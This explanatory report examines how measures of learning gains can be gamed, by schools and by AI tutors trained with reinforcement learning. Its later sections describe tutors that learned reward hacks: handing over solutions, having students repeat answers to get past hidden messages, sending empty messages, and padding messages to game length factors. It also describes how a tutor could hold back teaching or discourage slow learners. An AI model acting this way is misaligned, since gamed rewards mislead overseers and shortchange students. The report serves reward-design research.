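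An independent retest can reveal a falsely low starting score by showing that the child knows more than was recorded. If a school delays teaching until after the first assessment, however, the low score is correct, and someone would have to look at what happened in the classroom to detect the delay. Lynch and colleagues warned that schools might minimise learning at the start of reception to keep scores low. In their survey, 12 schools said they would definitely change the focus of class activities before the assessment and 36 said they might, although this could equally mean preparing children for the test or teaching them less.

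A baseline can be too low even when nobody intends it. Testing children before there has been time to hold anything back helps prevent deliberate underperformance, but children who have just started school often do not show what they can do. In *Reception baseline* (Morgan, 2024), Helen Pinnington, who leads early years teaching at a school in Hampshire, describes children who could not answer a maths question in the test but later showed the same skill while playing.

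An AI tutor that gives its own first quiz can also inflate a student's measured progress by keeping the first score low. It can grade the quiz harshly, if it does the grading, or teach very little until the quiz is over. Macina and colleagues prevented both by measuring the student before the conversation began. Their student was simulated, which made this easier than it would be with a nervous 4-year-old.

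### England's rules in 2025 and 2026

England's primary progress measures, which use the age-7 baseline, returned in autumn 2026 after a two-year gap. Pembroke writes that the gap arose because the pandemic had cancelled the age-7 assessments of the two previous year groups. The return should be short, because schools no longer have to carry out those assessments. The department will publish its first measures of progress from reception to age 11 in summer 2028, according to its page *Reception baseline assessment*. The new measures end the conflict over the age-7 results, but they will cover only all-through primaries. That leaves out infant, junior, first and middle schools, which Morgan reports are about 20% of the schools that teach primary-age children.

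The new baseline has been compulsory since 2021. *2026 reception baseline assessment* (2026) sets out the rules for the current school year, which require schools to test children in their first six weeks of reception. Children answer on a touchscreen, out loud or with toy bears. The software marks some answers and a member of staff marks the rest. Schools receive short written descriptions of how each child did, but no numerical scores.

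Another document titled *2026 reception baseline assessment* (2026) tells staff how to give the test. The adult should be someone the child knows, usually a teacher or teaching assistant from the school, and works with one child at a time. The software skips questions that a child's earlier answers suggest would be too hard. In exceptional cases, the adult can also end part of the test early because the questions are too hard for the child. Both features spare children repeated failure, but they also make a harsh judgement matter more, since one answer marked wrong might also keep the child from being asked later questions.

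*2025 reception baseline assessment* ruled out monitoring visits to schools for 2025–26, and the current rules do the same for 2026–27. The department instead reviews the data for oddities, such as a test completed outside school hours. If it finds that a school broke the rules in a way that affected the results, it leaves the affected pupils out of the progress measure. These checks might catch a school that invents results, but they seem unlikely to catch one that marks slightly too strictly, and they can't catch delayed teaching.

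Withholding the scores stops a school from aiming at a particular number, but a school that wants a low baseline doesn't need to know the number. Morgan also found that some teachers keep their own tallies anyway, though without the department's weights. The six-week limit and the automatic marking probably help more than withholding the scores, because they leave less time for delay and fewer answers that depend on judgement.

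*Early years experts demand 'urgent review' of RBA* (Tes, 2026) reports that more than 130 figures from the education sector also called for a review of the test in September 2026 because its use of touchscreens contradicts the government's own advice on screen time for young children.

### Raising the final score

The clearest evidence that final scores can be gamed comes from New York's Regents Examinations, which high school students take at the end of a course. Scores run from 0 to 100. A student needed at least 65 in each of five core subjects for a Regents diploma, and for some years 55 was enough for a lower-level diploma. Until 2012, teachers at the student's own school marked the exams.

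*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, by Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, reports sharp breaks at the pass marks in the distribution of test scores from New York City's schools. Students could hardly have caused these breaks, because only the graders had the chart that converts raw points into final scores. The paper estimates that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated more than 40% of the core-subject scores that would otherwise have fallen just below a pass mark, or about 6% of all the tests.

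Two reforms show how much the manipulation depended on re-marking and on who marked the exams. Previously, schools had to mark maths and science exams a second time if the score was between 60 and 64. In 2011 the state ordered schools to stop re-marking exams that fell just short, and manipulation dropped by about 80%. In 2012 teachers from other schools took over the marking at a few central sites, and the manipulation disappeared.

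The re-marking rule would have raised scores even if every teacher had marked honestly, because errors in students' favor moved some of them above the cutoff while no errors against them moved anyone back below it. A reward that counts only a student's gains is inflated by error in the same way.

The Regents study is not good evidence that rewarding schools for results makes teachers cheat. Every school in the city manipulated scores. A school near the bottom of the range manipulated 24% of its borderline scores, and one near the top manipulated almost 60%. But Dee and colleagues found that neither school accountability nor teachers' performance pay could explain the pattern, and they think teachers mostly wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. Earlier research they cite is mixed on incentives. In Chicago, Jacob and Levitt found manipulation in about 5% of elementary school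 classrooms, and its frequency responded strongly to small changes in incentives. In Israel, Lavy found that paying teachers for results had no effect on manipulation.

When a teacher raised a student's score above the passing mark, the student also became about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate. But the student became about 10 points less likely to complete the requirements for a more advanced diploma, apparently because passing let some students move on without having mastered the introductory material. A false measurement can therefore affect a person for better and worse, and these effects might show up on a later test as if the teaching had caused them.

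The teachers' inflated scores could be detected because they piled up just above the pass mark. A reward for the size of a gain has no pass mark and increases a little with each extra point at any level. Whoever marks the final test therefore has a reason to be slightly generous to everyone, and the distribution of scores would show no sudden break. An outside marker would remove the problem in either case, but without one, inflation would be harder to notice when the reward is for gains.

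### Teaching to the test

A teacher can raise scores without tampering with the marking by teaching mainly what the test is likely to contain. Dee and colleagues cite research by one of them, Brian Jacob, which found that pressure from test-based accountability led some teachers to narrow their lessons to the tested content.

The distortion can be large even when all of the learning is real. Suppose a subject has ten topics, a student knows half of each, and an hour of teaching raises the student's score on one topic by 0.1. The test covers the same four topics every year. If a tutor divides twenty hours equally among the ten topics, the student rises from 0.5 to 0.7 on each, and the test score rises by 0.2. If the tutor spends all twenty hours on the four tested topics, the student reaches 1.0 on each of those, and the test score rises by 0.5. The student's average across the whole subject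 is 0.7 either way, but the tutor's reward is two and a half times as large in the second case.

If a student spends some study time on test tricks instead of the subject, they end up knowing less. They might practise recognising the usual wording of a question or eliminating unlikely multiple-choice answers. The test score alone doesn't show whether the student spent that time on the subject or on tricks.

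A designer can make test questions less predictable by drawing different topics each time. If four topics were drawn at random after the teaching, both tutors in the example would produce the same expected gain of 0.2. This works only if the pool of questions is broad. If an AI tutor's post-test is always a variant of the problem just taught, its content is still roughly predictable.

Another check is to compare gains on the rewarded test with gains on a different test of the same subject, ideally one that nobody has a reason to prepare for. In the example, a test of all ten topics would show a gain of 0.2 for both tutors. If scores on an American state's own test rise much faster than scores on a test without consequences for schools, some of the gain is probably specific to the state test. Coaching could explain this, but the state test may also follow the state's curriculum more closely,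 and students may try harder when a result counts. The difference between the two gains is therefore a rough upper limit on the part due to coaching, provided the second test is a fair sample of the subject.

### Help at test time

A final score can also be too high because the student had help. This matters especially for AI tutors, since the tutor is often still open when the student answers the questions used to measure learning.

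Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, measured the same students with and without AI help. Their randomised trial included nearly a thousand high school students and ran over four ninety-minute mathematics sessions. The journalist Eric Dolan describes the set-up in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (2026). The trial took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher explained a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam on the same concepts without laptops, books or notes. Both the practice and the exam counted toward their grades, and independent graders marked the papers.

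During practice, one group had only textbooks and class notes. A second group had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, the same model with hidden instructions, written with teachers, to give hints instead of answers. The results below set the textbook group's average to 100 on each measure.

| Group | Practice problems, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
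| Textbook and notes | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | about 100 |

A company that judged GPT Base by practice scores would see a 48% improvement over the textbook group, even though students who used it scored 17% worse than that group on the exam, which they took without AI. With GPT Tutor, practice scores were more than twice as high as the textbook group's, but exam scores were not significantly different.

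The chat logs show that most students with GPT Base simply asked for the answer and got one, which may explain these results. According to Dolan, the answers were correct only 51% of the time, and students copied the wrong ones too. GPT Tutor's hidden instructions included the correct solutions, so some of its lead in practice probably came from more accurate help rather than better teaching. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023, so a student who copied from one would presumably get a higher practice score than these students did, without being better prepared for the exam.

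The trial shows which behaviour training on students' scores would favour if students earned those scores with the chatbot's help still available. It doesn't show a system learning to exploit the scores, because nobody trained either chatbot on them. Subtracting the student's score on a baseline test taken alone would not remove that incentive, just as it doesn't stop a tutor from leaking answers.

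A reward based on how much students feel they have learned would also have overrated both systems. Dolan reports that students with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as the others. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, although their exam scores only matched those of the textbook group.

The result comes from one school and one subject, when chatbots were new to the students, and some other experiments have found that access to AI improves learning. The exam also came right after the practice, so it measured what students could do alone at the end of a ninety-minute session. The rankings might change again on a test a month later.

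## How can rewarding progress distort who is taught, and when?

Rewarding progress can also change how teachers teach, even if every score is accurate. A teacher may do less this year to keep next year's target low, concentrate on the pupils whose scores rise most easily, or cram pupils for a test that comes right after the lesson. Most of the evidence on the first two comes from American schools, and the evidence on cramming comes mainly from memory experiments.

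### The ratchet effect

If a company uses each post-test score as the baseline for the next session, every good result makes the next one harder to achieve. People under such a rule hold back to keep their next target low, a response economists call the *ratchet effect*.

The economist Martin Weitzman published the best-known model of it in 1980. In the simple version that Macartney (2015), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, sets out, an employer pays a worker

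b × (yₜ − αyₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is this year's output and yₜ₋₁ is last year's. The number b is the pay for each unit above the target, and α determines how much of last year's output goes into the target. One more unit of output earns the worker b this year, but it raises next year's target by α and so costs the worker bα next year. With a discount factor of δ, the extra unit is worth

b − δbα = b(1 − δα).

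If b = 1, δ = 0.9 and α = 1, the worker gains 1 now for each extra unit of output but loses the equivalent of 0.9 later, so the net reward for that unit falls from 1 to 0.1. How much output falls depends on how quickly the work gets harder. If the effort needed for one more unit rises in proportion to output, output also falls by 90%.

With α = 1 and no discounting, the middle years' output cancels out, so the worker's total pay depends only on output in the first and last years. The same cancellation stops a tutor from profiting by letting a skill lapse and reteaching it. This can be a sensible way to reward teaching, because much of a skill lasts from one test to the next. But a factory has to make its goods afresh every year, and this pay scheme gives the worker no reason to make an effort in the middle years.

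Schools are somewhere in the middle, since pupils keep part of what they learn. Macartney's own model therefore adds γ, the share of an extra point this year that carries over into next year's score. An extra point then raises next year's score by γ and next year's target by α, so the school loses α − γ. The school has a reason to hold back if α is larger than γ, but not if they are equal. That reason is stronger the longer the school will keep the pupil, because each further year brings another loss.

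### A test in North Carolina

In the 1996–97 school year, North Carolina began paying bonuses for pupils' gains in reading and mathematics. The state set each school a target gain, predicted from its pupils' earlier scores. If a school met its target, every teacher and the principal received $750, or $1,500 if it met a target 10% higher. The larger bonus was about 5% of an experienced teacher's annual salary.

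Some of the state's schools run from kindergarten to grade 5, when pupils are about 11, and others continue to grade 8. If fifth-graders score very high at a school that ends at grade 5, the target rises for the middle school they move to. A school that runs to grade 8 has to meet the higher target itself, so it has less reason to push for very high scores in grade 5.

The difference should also grow as pupils approach grade 5. In a simplified version of Macartney's model, a school's effort, as a share of what it would be if targets ignored past results, is

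1 − δ(α − γ)(1 + δγ + (δγ)² + …),

with one term in the last bracket for each grade the pupil will still spend at the school. Suppose δ = 0.9, α = 1 and γ = 0.8. In grade 3, effort would be 0.69 at the school that ends at grade 5 and 0.48 at the one that continues, a gap of 0.21. The gap would be 0.29 in grade 4 and 0.40 in grade 5, where the shorter school no longer has any reason to hold back.

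Macartney tested this prediction with scores from 1994 to 2005. About 849 schools in the data ended at grade 5 and 97 ran to grade 8. Comparing the two groups directly would be misleading because almost all the schools that ran to grade 8 were in rural areas and served somewhat different families. Macartney therefore used a *triple-difference* design, which measures how much scores rose after the bonuses began, compares that rise between the two kinds of school, and then compares the gap in grade 5 with the gap in grade 4. The last step removes any influence that affected both grades equally, such as a change in the families who moved to rural areas.

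| Rise in average score after the bonuses began | Schools ending at grade 5 | Schools ending at grade 8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | 8.77 | 7.31 | 1.46 |
| Grade 4 | 7.52 | 7.05 | 0.47 |
| Grade 5 minus grade 4 | | | 0.99 |

The final figure of 0.99 points is 5.9% of a standard deviation in grade 5 scores. Without adjustments for pupils' backgrounds and teachers' qualifications, it is 0.80 points, or 4.7%. For comparison, Macartney cites estimates that teachers account for 8 to 15% of a standard deviation in test scores. Scores rose at both kinds of school, so if longer schools held back, their scores rose by less than they could have.

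The gap was larger, between 1.43 and 1.66 points, among schools that kept the same range of grades throughout. Macartney also repeated the analysis as if the bonuses had begun in other years, and the estimate was highest for the true starting year (1.66 points, against 1.08 for 1996 and 0.99 for 1998). But the model predicts that the shorter schools will also be ahead in grades 3 and 4. Among schools with a stable range of grades, they were slightly behind in both, though neither estimate is precise enough to distinguish from zero. A second comparison, with schools that ended at grade 6, found a gap in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant once Macartney left out schools that had changed their range, which left only 36 schools ending at grade 6.

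Nobody observed how hard the teachers worked, so the pattern could also have come from principals moving their best teachers to the later grades. Principals seem to have done this to some extent. Among teachers with up to twelve years' experience who changed grades in 1998, the stronger ones moved up by about a quarter of a grade relative to the weaker ones. Macartney estimates that effort explains more than half of the gap and these moves explain the rest. Either response gives grade 3 pupils weaker teaching now and better teaching later.

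Schools may also have held back on teaching before the rewarded years began. Pupils took a test at the start of grade 3 that served as the baseline for that year, and schools earned nothing for high scores on it. After the bonuses began, scores on this test barely rose, while those in grades 3 to 5 rose substantially. Schools may have wanted a low baseline, but they may equally have concentrated on the grades that could earn a bonus.

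The study appeared in the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 2016 with the same main conclusion. There seems to have been no direct replication or challenge since, so the estimate of the effect's size comes from one state's scheme. The incentive follows from the formula, but schools elsewhere may respond to it more or less strongly.

An AI tutor would learn to hold back only if its results raised a target that it faces again and its training counted the reward from those later sessions. A tutor trained on separate conversations meets neither condition. If its reward covers a whole course, each post-test becomes the next baseline, and students forget some of the material between sessions, the tutor is in the same position as a school that runs to grade 8. It then has a reason to save its best teaching for the last few sessions, when students have less time left to forget it. Demanding larger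 gains from each new version of the tutor does not by itself create this incentive, because the current version is not trained on its successors' rewards.

### Which pupils get the attention

Before gain targets became popular, many school systems judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a pass mark. Under this rule, a school benefits little from helping pupils who will pass anyway or who are too far behind to pass this year. It benefits most from focusing on pupils just below the mark, a practice researchers call *educational triage*.

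Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, found that reading and mathematics scores in Chicago rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest, after each of two reforms. The first was the city's own accountability system, introduced in 1996. The second was the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which followed in 2002 and judged schools mainly by pass rates.

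Research outside Chicago is mixed. In *Status versus Growth*, Ladd and Lauen (2009) cite a study in Washington State with results like Chicago's, but also one in seven states that found little or no harm to the weakest pupils. In Texas, Randall Reback found that the weakest pupils made larger gains than expected when their school had a realistic chance of a better rating, even if they had no chance of passing. Reback suggests that schools improved basic mathematics teaching for everyone, which would also help pupils far from the pass mark. The height of the pass mark should also matter, because a lower mark puts more of the weakest pupils within reach of passing.

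A gain target removes the extra incentive to focus on pupils near the pass mark, because an extra point counts the same for everyone. The school still has a reason to spend its time on whoever gains the most from it, and who that is can depend on how gain is calculated. Suppose an hour of tutoring raises one pupil's score from 0.20 to 0.26 and another's from 0.80 to 0.83. The weaker pupil's raw gain is twice as large. But normalised gain, which divides raw gain by the room left for improvement, is twice as large for the stronger pupil, at 15% (0.03/0.20) compared with 7.5% (0.06/0.80).

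North Carolina is a good place to compare the two kinds of target because its schools faced both from 2003. Ladd and Lauen used about 4.7 million yearly pupil records from 1997 to 2007 to see which pupils progressed fastest in schools that had missed a target the year before. They compared pupils at each level with pupils just above the standard for their grade, which was also the pass mark.

In schools that had missed only the gain target, the weakest pupils gained about 0.06 standard deviations more in mathematics than this comparison group, and the strongest about 0.04 more. In reading, only the strongest had a clear advantage, of about 0.03. In schools that had missed only the pass-rate target, pupils below the pass mark made more progress in both subjects, but high achievers made less, especially in reading.

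Gain targets therefore seem to have avoided the harm to high achievers. It is harder to tell whether they prevented triage, because Ladd and Lauen found little or no triage under either target. They suspect this is because North Carolina's pass mark was low, with about 80% of pupils already above it. Because so many more pupils were above the mark than below it, the overall benefit of pressure from the gain target also went somewhat more to stronger pupils.

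These advantages are all relative, so they don't show whether the weakest and strongest pupils in schools that had missed the gain target gained in absolute terms or merely fell behind less. Pupils just above the pass mark progressed more slowly in those schools than in schools that had met their targets. As Ladd and Lauen point out, nobody knows how any of these pupils would have done without the targets.

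In an early draft of the study, from 2012, Macartney estimated that the same teaching effort would produce a larger gain in an abler pupil, which is one reason gain targets might favour strong pupils. This explanation fits the reading results better than the mathematics results, where the weakest pupils had the largest advantage.

An AI tutor could favour some students in the same way if it decided how to divide its time among them. A tutor with one student per conversation and a fixed number of turns can't shift time between students, but it can still learn a way of teaching that suits some at the expense of others. Suppose half of its students gain 0.30 from a fast, abstract style and the other half gain nothing from it, while a slower style gives everyone a gain of 0.14. Training on the average gain would favour the fast style, because its average is 0.15. This could happen even if the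 tutor had no control over enrolment, as long as it couldn't tell the two groups apart or learned only one of the styles well.

### Leaving pupils out

A school can also raise its average gain without teaching anyone better. If four pupils gain 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.05, the average is 0.20. Excluding the last pupil raises it to 0.25. Ladd and Lauen cite research in which schools under pressure appeared to use discipline selectively, or to reclassify pupils as needing special education, so that they would not take the tests.

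That research does not separate gain targets from pass marks, though they give schools reasons to exclude different pupils. A school judged by pass rates benefits from losing pupils who are likely to fail, while one judged by gains benefits from losing pupils who are likely to improve little. The latter may include high achievers already close to full marks, whom a school judged by pass rates would want to keep.

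Rewarding the total gain instead of the average weakens this incentive. In the example, leaving out the fourth pupil would reduce the total from 0.80 to 0.75. But the teacher could still raise the total by spending that time on another pupil who would gain more than 0.05. The teacher would also have an incentive to drop anyone whose score is likely to fall.

An AI tutor that could accept or refuse students could choose them as a selective school does, for example by taking those who have just had an unusually bad test. A tutor without that power may still influence who stays. People can close an app far more easily than they can leave a school, and a student who never takes the post-test has no measured gain. If the company averages only the gains of students who finish, the tutor's score rises when slow learners give up, so tedious or discouraging replies to them could raise its reward.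 Training could reinforce such replies only if some students quit during training, as real users would, so using simulated students that always stay to the end would prevent this.

### Cramming and spacing

Rankings of teachers or schools also depend on the length of the period measured. *Reconciling long term education policy goals with short term school accountability models* (2019) found that rankings of American schools by pupils' growth differed greatly between short and long periods. Official systems often use only two or three years of scores, although their aims include preparing pupils for college. An AI tutor's pupils may be tested within minutes of the lesson.

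*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments in which that delay mattered. It uses *performance* for what a person can do during practice or right after it, and *learning* for the more lasting change. Many of the experiments compare *massed* practice, which puts repetitions close together, with *spaced* practice, which spreads them out. Massed practice often works as well or better at first, but spaced practice usually works better later.

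In an experiment by Balota, Duchek and Paullin, adults studied unrelated pairs of words, such as "kitten" and "dime", several times, either close together or spread out. The researchers tested each pair after the person had seen either 2 or 20 other items. People remembered the pairs repeated close together better after 2 items, but the spaced pairs better after 20. This held for people aged 18 to 25 and those aged 61 to 76.

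A study by Kristine Bloom and Thomas Shuell used delays closer to those of a classroom. High school students learned French vocabulary for 30 minutes, either all on one day or split evenly over three consecutive days. The two groups did almost equally well on a test right after the last session, but seven days later, the students who had spread out their study remembered more words. A tutor judged only by the first test would have had no reason to prefer the spaced schedule.

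Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor had participants learn to calculate the volumes of four kinds of solid. One group finished all the problems on one kind before moving to the next, and the other group got them in a mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the second group solved more a week later. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2021), in *Spacing and Interleaving Effects Require Distinct Theoretical Bases*, argue that the benefits of mixing problems and of spacing them have different causes. Whatever the cause, a tutor judged by performance during practice would have a reason to avoid mixing problems.

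Many experiments support the general advantage of spacing. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks*, by Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, reviews 317 of them from 184 articles. It is less clear how long after practice a test must be given to favour the better schedule, and the delay seems to vary with the task. When John Shea and Robyn Morgan taught people sequences of arm movements, those who practised in mixed order were slower during practice but already did better overall on a test ten minutes later.

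The timing of a test could greatly affect a tutor's reward. Suppose a student who starts at 0.40 would score 0.80 immediately after massed practice and 0.50 a week later, but 0.70 and 0.60 after spaced practice. If the tutor is rewarded for the gain in score, an immediate test gives it 0.40 for massed practice and 0.30 for spaced practice. A test a week later reverses the ranking, giving it 0.10 for massed practice and 0.20 for spaced practice. Asking students which schedule they prefer would not necessarily help. Soderstrom and Bjork report that people tend to judge how much they are learning by how well they perform during practice, and may therefore prefer the worse schedule.

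Rewarding speed can also favour massed practice. In a study for the British postal service, Alan Baddeley and D. J. A. Longman taught postal workers to type postcodes. Workers with shorter daily sessions needed more days to reach any level of skill than those who practised for several hours a day, but they retained the skill better. A reward that shrinks with each day would therefore favour the long sessions, at least until someone tested retention.

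An AI tutor could learn to make students cram only if it controlled pacing, meaning when a student practises or in what order the exercises come. A homework app that chooses every exercise has far more of this control than a tutor that helps with one assigned problem. In Bloom and Shuell's experiment, students did equally well on an immediate test whether they practised in one half-hour session or three ten-minute sessions. Even with equal scores, the reward may favour the single session, because some students who would finish it would not come back for the third short one, and the app would lose the reward for their gains.

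## What do AI tutors learn when rewarded for learning gains?

Researchers can train a language model as a tutor by having it teach another language model thousands of times and rewarding it when the other model's answers improve. The student model costs little to run and, unlike a human student, can take the same test sixteen times in a row without getting bored. But its scores can rise for reasons that have little to do with learning, and much of the work on these tutors involves finding and removing those reasons.

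### Why handing over the answer pays

TutorRL, a method developed by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, trains an AI tutor on 10,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The student model solved each problem between 1% and 60% of the time on its own. For each problem, the tutor held eight conversations with the student, each up to sixteen turns long. After each conversation, the student tried the problem eight times, and its share of correct answers became the main part of the tutor's reward. Training then made the tutor more likely to repeat what it had written in the higher-scoring conversations and less likely to repeat what it had written in the others.

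The student took this test on the problem it had just discussed, and it could still see the whole conversation. If the tutor had stated the solution, the student only had to copy it. Stating the solution, or leaving the student only trivial work, is called *answer handover*.

To discourage it, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had another language model judge every conversation. The judge checked whether the tutor had given too much away, and whether its messages were short and natural and left most of the talking to the student. If any verdict was negative, the tutor lost a fixed amount, λ:

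reward = share of correct answers − λ (only if the judge rejects the conversation).

Suppose a student gets a problem right 55% of the time after good teaching and 95% of the time after hearing the answer. Without a penalty, the tutor earns an average reward of 0.55 for teaching and 0.95 for telling. If the penalty λ is 0.5, telling earns 0.45, so teaching earns more. But on a harder problem, where good teaching gets the student only to 30%, telling still earns more (0.45 versus 0.30). A penalty of 1 would be enough for every problem if the judge caught every handover, because the student's score can't exceed 1. If the judge catches only 60% of them, telling earns 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 on average, which is more than teaching earns on the harder problem.

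The results below come from 500 problems that the tutors had not seen in training, and a different model judged the handovers. "Improvement" is the percentage-point rise in the student's share of correct answers.

| Tutor | Improvement | Conversations with handover |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained without a penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
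| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training on this reward tripled how often the tutor gave answers away. Larger penalties mostly reduced both the giveaways and the student's improvement. The trend wasn't smooth, probably because training runs differ by chance. The measured improvement includes answers the student copied, so its fall from 36.2 to 21.2 points doesn't show that the student learned less.

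The penalty alone does not produce a good tutor either. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues removed the student's score from the reward, leaving only the judge's assessment, the tutor gave away the solution in 3.4% of conversations. But the student improved by only 7.6 points, less than with the untrained model.

It can also be hard to tell whether a tutor has handed over the answer. In one problem, someone presses a calculator's square-root key instead of its squaring key and gets 9, and the student has to work out what the result should have been. The number entered was 81, so the right answer is 81², or 6,561. A tutor trained with a penalty of 0.75 told the student that the original number must be 9² and asked what that was. When the student replied 81, the tutor said this was the correct answer to the whole problem and added that "we're not giving the answer away". Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues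 present this conversation as an example of good guidance, even though the tutor gave away an incorrect answer.

### A test on a new problem

Macina and colleagues, two of whom also worked on TutorRL, redesigned the test in October 2026 so that telling the student the answer would no longer raise the reward.

They made two changes to the test. First, they tested the student on a problem that the student had not discussed. For example, after a lesson on finding the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the student had to find the same sum for 34,034. A language model wrote these variants by changing the numbers or the story, then solved each one without seeing the intended answer. The researchers used a variant only if the model's solution matched the intended answer. They also measured the baseline on the variant.

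The second change was to hide the tutor's side of the conversation during the test. The student sees its own earlier messages, but a placeholder replaces each of the tutor's. The tutor can therefore raise the score only by getting the student to write down something useful. Macina and colleagues base this on findings that people learn more from what they work out and explain themselves than from what they passively read.

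They then added two pass-or-fail conditions, which another language model judges by majority vote. The tutor must not hand over the solution, and what it tells the student must be correct. The tutor fails the first condition if it names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out the solution so fully that only arithmetic remains. Hints phrased as questions are judged the same way, so asking what the student gets after factoring out x counts as telling the student to factor out x.

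The reward starts from the normalised gain (the rise in score divided by the room left for improvement) if the student improves, and from the plain difference between the two scores if the score falls. A positive gain is then multiplied by an efficiency factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks when the tutor's messages or private reasoning run too long. A conversation that fails either condition gets a reward of −0.2, whatever the student scores. The rewards below are for a student who got 4 out of 16 attempts right before the conversation.

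| Conversation | Correct afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both conditions, with short messages | 10 of 16 | 0.50 |
| Meets both conditions, with an efficiency factor of 0.5 | 10 of 16 | 0.25 |
| Meets both conditions, but confuses the student | 2 of 16 | −0.125 |
| Hands over the solution | 10 of 16 | −0.20 |

Using the plain difference for losses avoids the huge negative scores that normalised gain can give to students near the top of the scale, but it also rewards risk. Suppose every student starts at 0.5. A cautious way of teaching that leaves them all there earns nothing. A riskier one that takes half of them to 0.7 and the other half to 0.3 earns +0.4 for each student who improves and −0.2 for each who declines. That averages +0.1, though the students' average score has not changed. The fixed penalty for giving the answer away creates another odd incentive. A tutor loses 0.375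 when a student falls from 10 correct attempts to 4, so one that has badly confused a student would lose less by giving the answer away.

During development, some tutors learned to get around the test. One trick was to tell the student the answer and ask it to repeat it, because the test hid the tutor's messages but not the student's. Another was to send messages without any content and collect the reward for whatever the student worked out alone. The correctness condition now also rejects conversations in which the tutor dictates text to the student or makes no attempt to teach. A judge has to recognise these tricks, so the test still needs one even though it hides the tutor's messages.

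The efficiency factor needed similar protection. A message of 300 tokens (word fragments), twice the allowance, gets a factor of 0.5. If the formula averaged over messages, a tutor could raise the average to 0.95 by adding ten remarks of 15 tokens each. Macina and colleagues instead weight each message by its length, which gives 0.67 in this example.

### A reward that barely notices telling

Macina and colleagues trained versions of a small tutor with 4 billion parameters, each missing one part of the design. They tested each version on 494 new problems, using the full test with the new problem and the hidden messages. They also had each version write the next reply in recorded lessons with human teachers. A scoring model built to recognise good teaching then compared that reply with the teacher's own.

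| Version of the tutor | Measured gain | Handover | Reply preferred to the teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the same problem in training | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Without hidden messages in training | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

Removing the two conditions doubled the rate at which the tutor handed over the solution but left the learning gain almost unchanged. The simulated student improved by about the same amount whether it worked out the solution or copied it. Macina and colleagues conclude that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". This is because training compares several conversations about the same problem and reinforces those with a higher reward. If a conversation in which the tutor hands over the solution and one in which it asks questions both produce a gain of 0.24, training favors neither,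 and the tutor keeps its original habits.

This differs from TutorRL, where giving students the answer earned more reward than teaching them, and training made it more common. Here it is unclear whether training without the conditions increased how often the model handed over the solution. The untrained model did so in 17% of conversations, but 70% of its messages couldn't reveal anything because they reached the student empty, after the model had used up its length limit on private reasoning.

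The lowest handover rate in the table, 13%, has the same problem. It comes from the version trained without hidden messages, where 27% of the tutor's messages were empty and 40% of its conversations broke off early. So the rate isn't evidence that hiding the messages makes handover worse.

The measured gain depends little on whether the tutor hands over the solution, and results from a larger model show this even more clearly. Before training, a 14-billion-parameter model handed over the solution in 98% of conversations, and the student gained 0.19. After training with the full design, it handed over the solution in 32%, and the student gained 0.21. The difference in gain is small enough to be chance. The student gained 0.10 even with the 4-billion-parameter model that sent mostly empty messages, so much of the gain in these tests probably comes from the student's own attempts.

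The two conditions made tutors hand over the solution less often, but did not stop it entirely. The small tutor still did so in 31% of conversations after training with the full design. The largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, did so in 9%, the same rate as before training. Its measured gain still rose from 0.22 to 0.29, so it seems to have improved at something other than withholding answers.

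How often tutors give away the solution can be compared only within a single study. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that the model they started from gave it away in 29% of conversations, but Macina and colleagues tested the same model and found 93%. The two teams used different judges and somewhat different conversations. A company could make its tutor look three times better or worse on this measure by choosing another judge.

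The comparison also rests on one training run for each version of one small model. The reported error margins account for variation across test problems but not across training runs, so another run might give noticeably different rates. Macina and colleagues present the comparison as evidence of which behaviour each part affects, and do not claim that every part is necessary.

### How training changed the teaching

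Macina and colleagues classified the largest tutor's moves before and after training in 100 situations taken from real lessons, with a different language model playing the student. Explanations fell from 18.5% of its moves to 3.9%, and supplied answers from 15.5% to 2.2%. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%, and requests for justification from 9.0% to 21.8%.

The trained tutor gave fewer explanations and answers largely because the two conditions directly penalise telling. It also asked for justification more often, although nothing in the reward refers to such requests. When the topic was two number sequences, for instance, the trained tutor asked for the key difference between them, while the untrained model explained it. A request like this leads the student to write down its reasoning, which it can then use on the test.

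Macina and colleagues therefore say that the tutor discovered the move through training. But its training instructions also told it that students remember best what they "put into their own words". The two conditions had also discouraged explaining, so the tutor had to do something else. To separate these influences, researchers would need to compare the moves of tutors trained with and without the hidden messages.

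The tutor also stopped assigning independent work, because the benefits of withdrawing help come only after the conversation ends and so earn no reward.

Encouragement earned no reward either, but it stayed at about 2% of the tutor's moves. The difference is possibly because praise fits into a message that also asks a question, while sending the student off to work alone uses a turn that could have earned a reward. A tutor trained this way learns neither to encourage students nor to make itself unnecessary, although both might matter a good deal to a child learning mathematics.

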